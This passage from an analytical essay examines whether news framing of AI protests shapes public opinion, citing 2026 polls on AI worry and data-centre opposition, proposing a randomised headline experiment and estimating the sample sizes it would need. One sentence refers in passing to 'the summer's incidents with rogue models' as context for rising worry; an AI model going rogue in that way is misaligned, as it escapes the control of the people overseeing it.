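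People probably also have weaker opinions about AI than about the older causes. Most Americans had opinions about race and policing before the experiments, and those opinions limited what a frame could do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, point out that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. Weaker opinions may be easier to change, so framing could affect opinions of AI protests more than opinions of abortion or climate protests. This is a guess, though, and a news report may also have little effect on someone who has no interest in AI.

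A direct test would be easy to arrange because the materials already exist. Fortune and OPB published nearly the same report on the attack on Altman's home, but only one used "AI doomer" in the headline. A researcher could assign the headlines to readers at random and ask about all four outcomes. The questions on AI could be modeled on *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which used the same questions before and after the reading, on topics such as AI's overall effect on society and how far testing can prevent harm.

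The experiment would need about 440 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as big as McLeod and Detenber's 0.133, and about 3,500 for one of 0.047.

### Why rising worry is weak evidence

Polls from autumn 2026 show widespread unease about AI. Among Americans, 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), 64% thought it was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), and 57% thought it was bad for society (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). Protesters had been saying such things for three years, and they and their coverage may have contributed to this unease, though these figures alone don't show that they did.

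The three polls can't show whether the framing of protests changed opinion, because they all came out within weeks of Jacob Coxon's widely read warning and after the summer's incidents with rogue models. Their questions also differ too much for the results to be read as a trend. For example, a person can be concerned about human survival without thinking that AI is bad for society today.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same questions in the spring and again between 16 June and 19 July, when it surveyed 1,320 adults. In the later survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, and 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Neither figure had changed significantly since the spring. The attack on Altman's home probably happened between the two surveys, and if it changed public opinion, the change did not show in these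 answers by the summer.

Opposition to local data centres, however, had risen by 12 points in four months, to 61%. Support for building them locally had been falling for at least a year, from 51% in March 2025 to about 25% in April 2026, according to polls collected in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (2026). The reported reasons for opposing them don't depend on having heard of PauseAI. People told Gallup (2026) they were concerned about the environment and their quality of life, and Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) added general economic insecurity. Axios also found that only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home.

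More people have also used AI or learned about it. *The More People Learn About AI* (Wilkins, 2026), published in Futurism, reported that negative feeling had grown along with familiarity. AI's spread through work and daily life could have caused both. The Philadelphia Inquirer likewise attributed most of the public's pessimism in April to immediate concerns, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships.

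Public opinion can also affect coverage. Editors are more likely to cover protests when their readers already care about the issue, so a rise in public worry could lead to more protest coverage even if coverage didn't cause the worry.

Worry is also a poor measure of support for what the protesters want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That is closer to PauseAI's position than to Stop AI's, and may be weaker than what either group wants. Wording can also matter a great deal. Navigator Research tested two replies to the case for data centres, and a call to build them with protections for consumers and the environment did 40 points better than a call to "slow or stop" their construction.

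National polls would probably miss the effect of a protest even if there were one. If coverage of a march reached 5% of American adults and made one in ten of them newly worried about AI, a large effect for a news report, national worry would rise by half a percentage point. A poll the size of Annenberg's has a margin of error of at least 2.7 points. To detect such a small change, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a protest, as the M25 researchers did, and ask which of them had seen it in the news.
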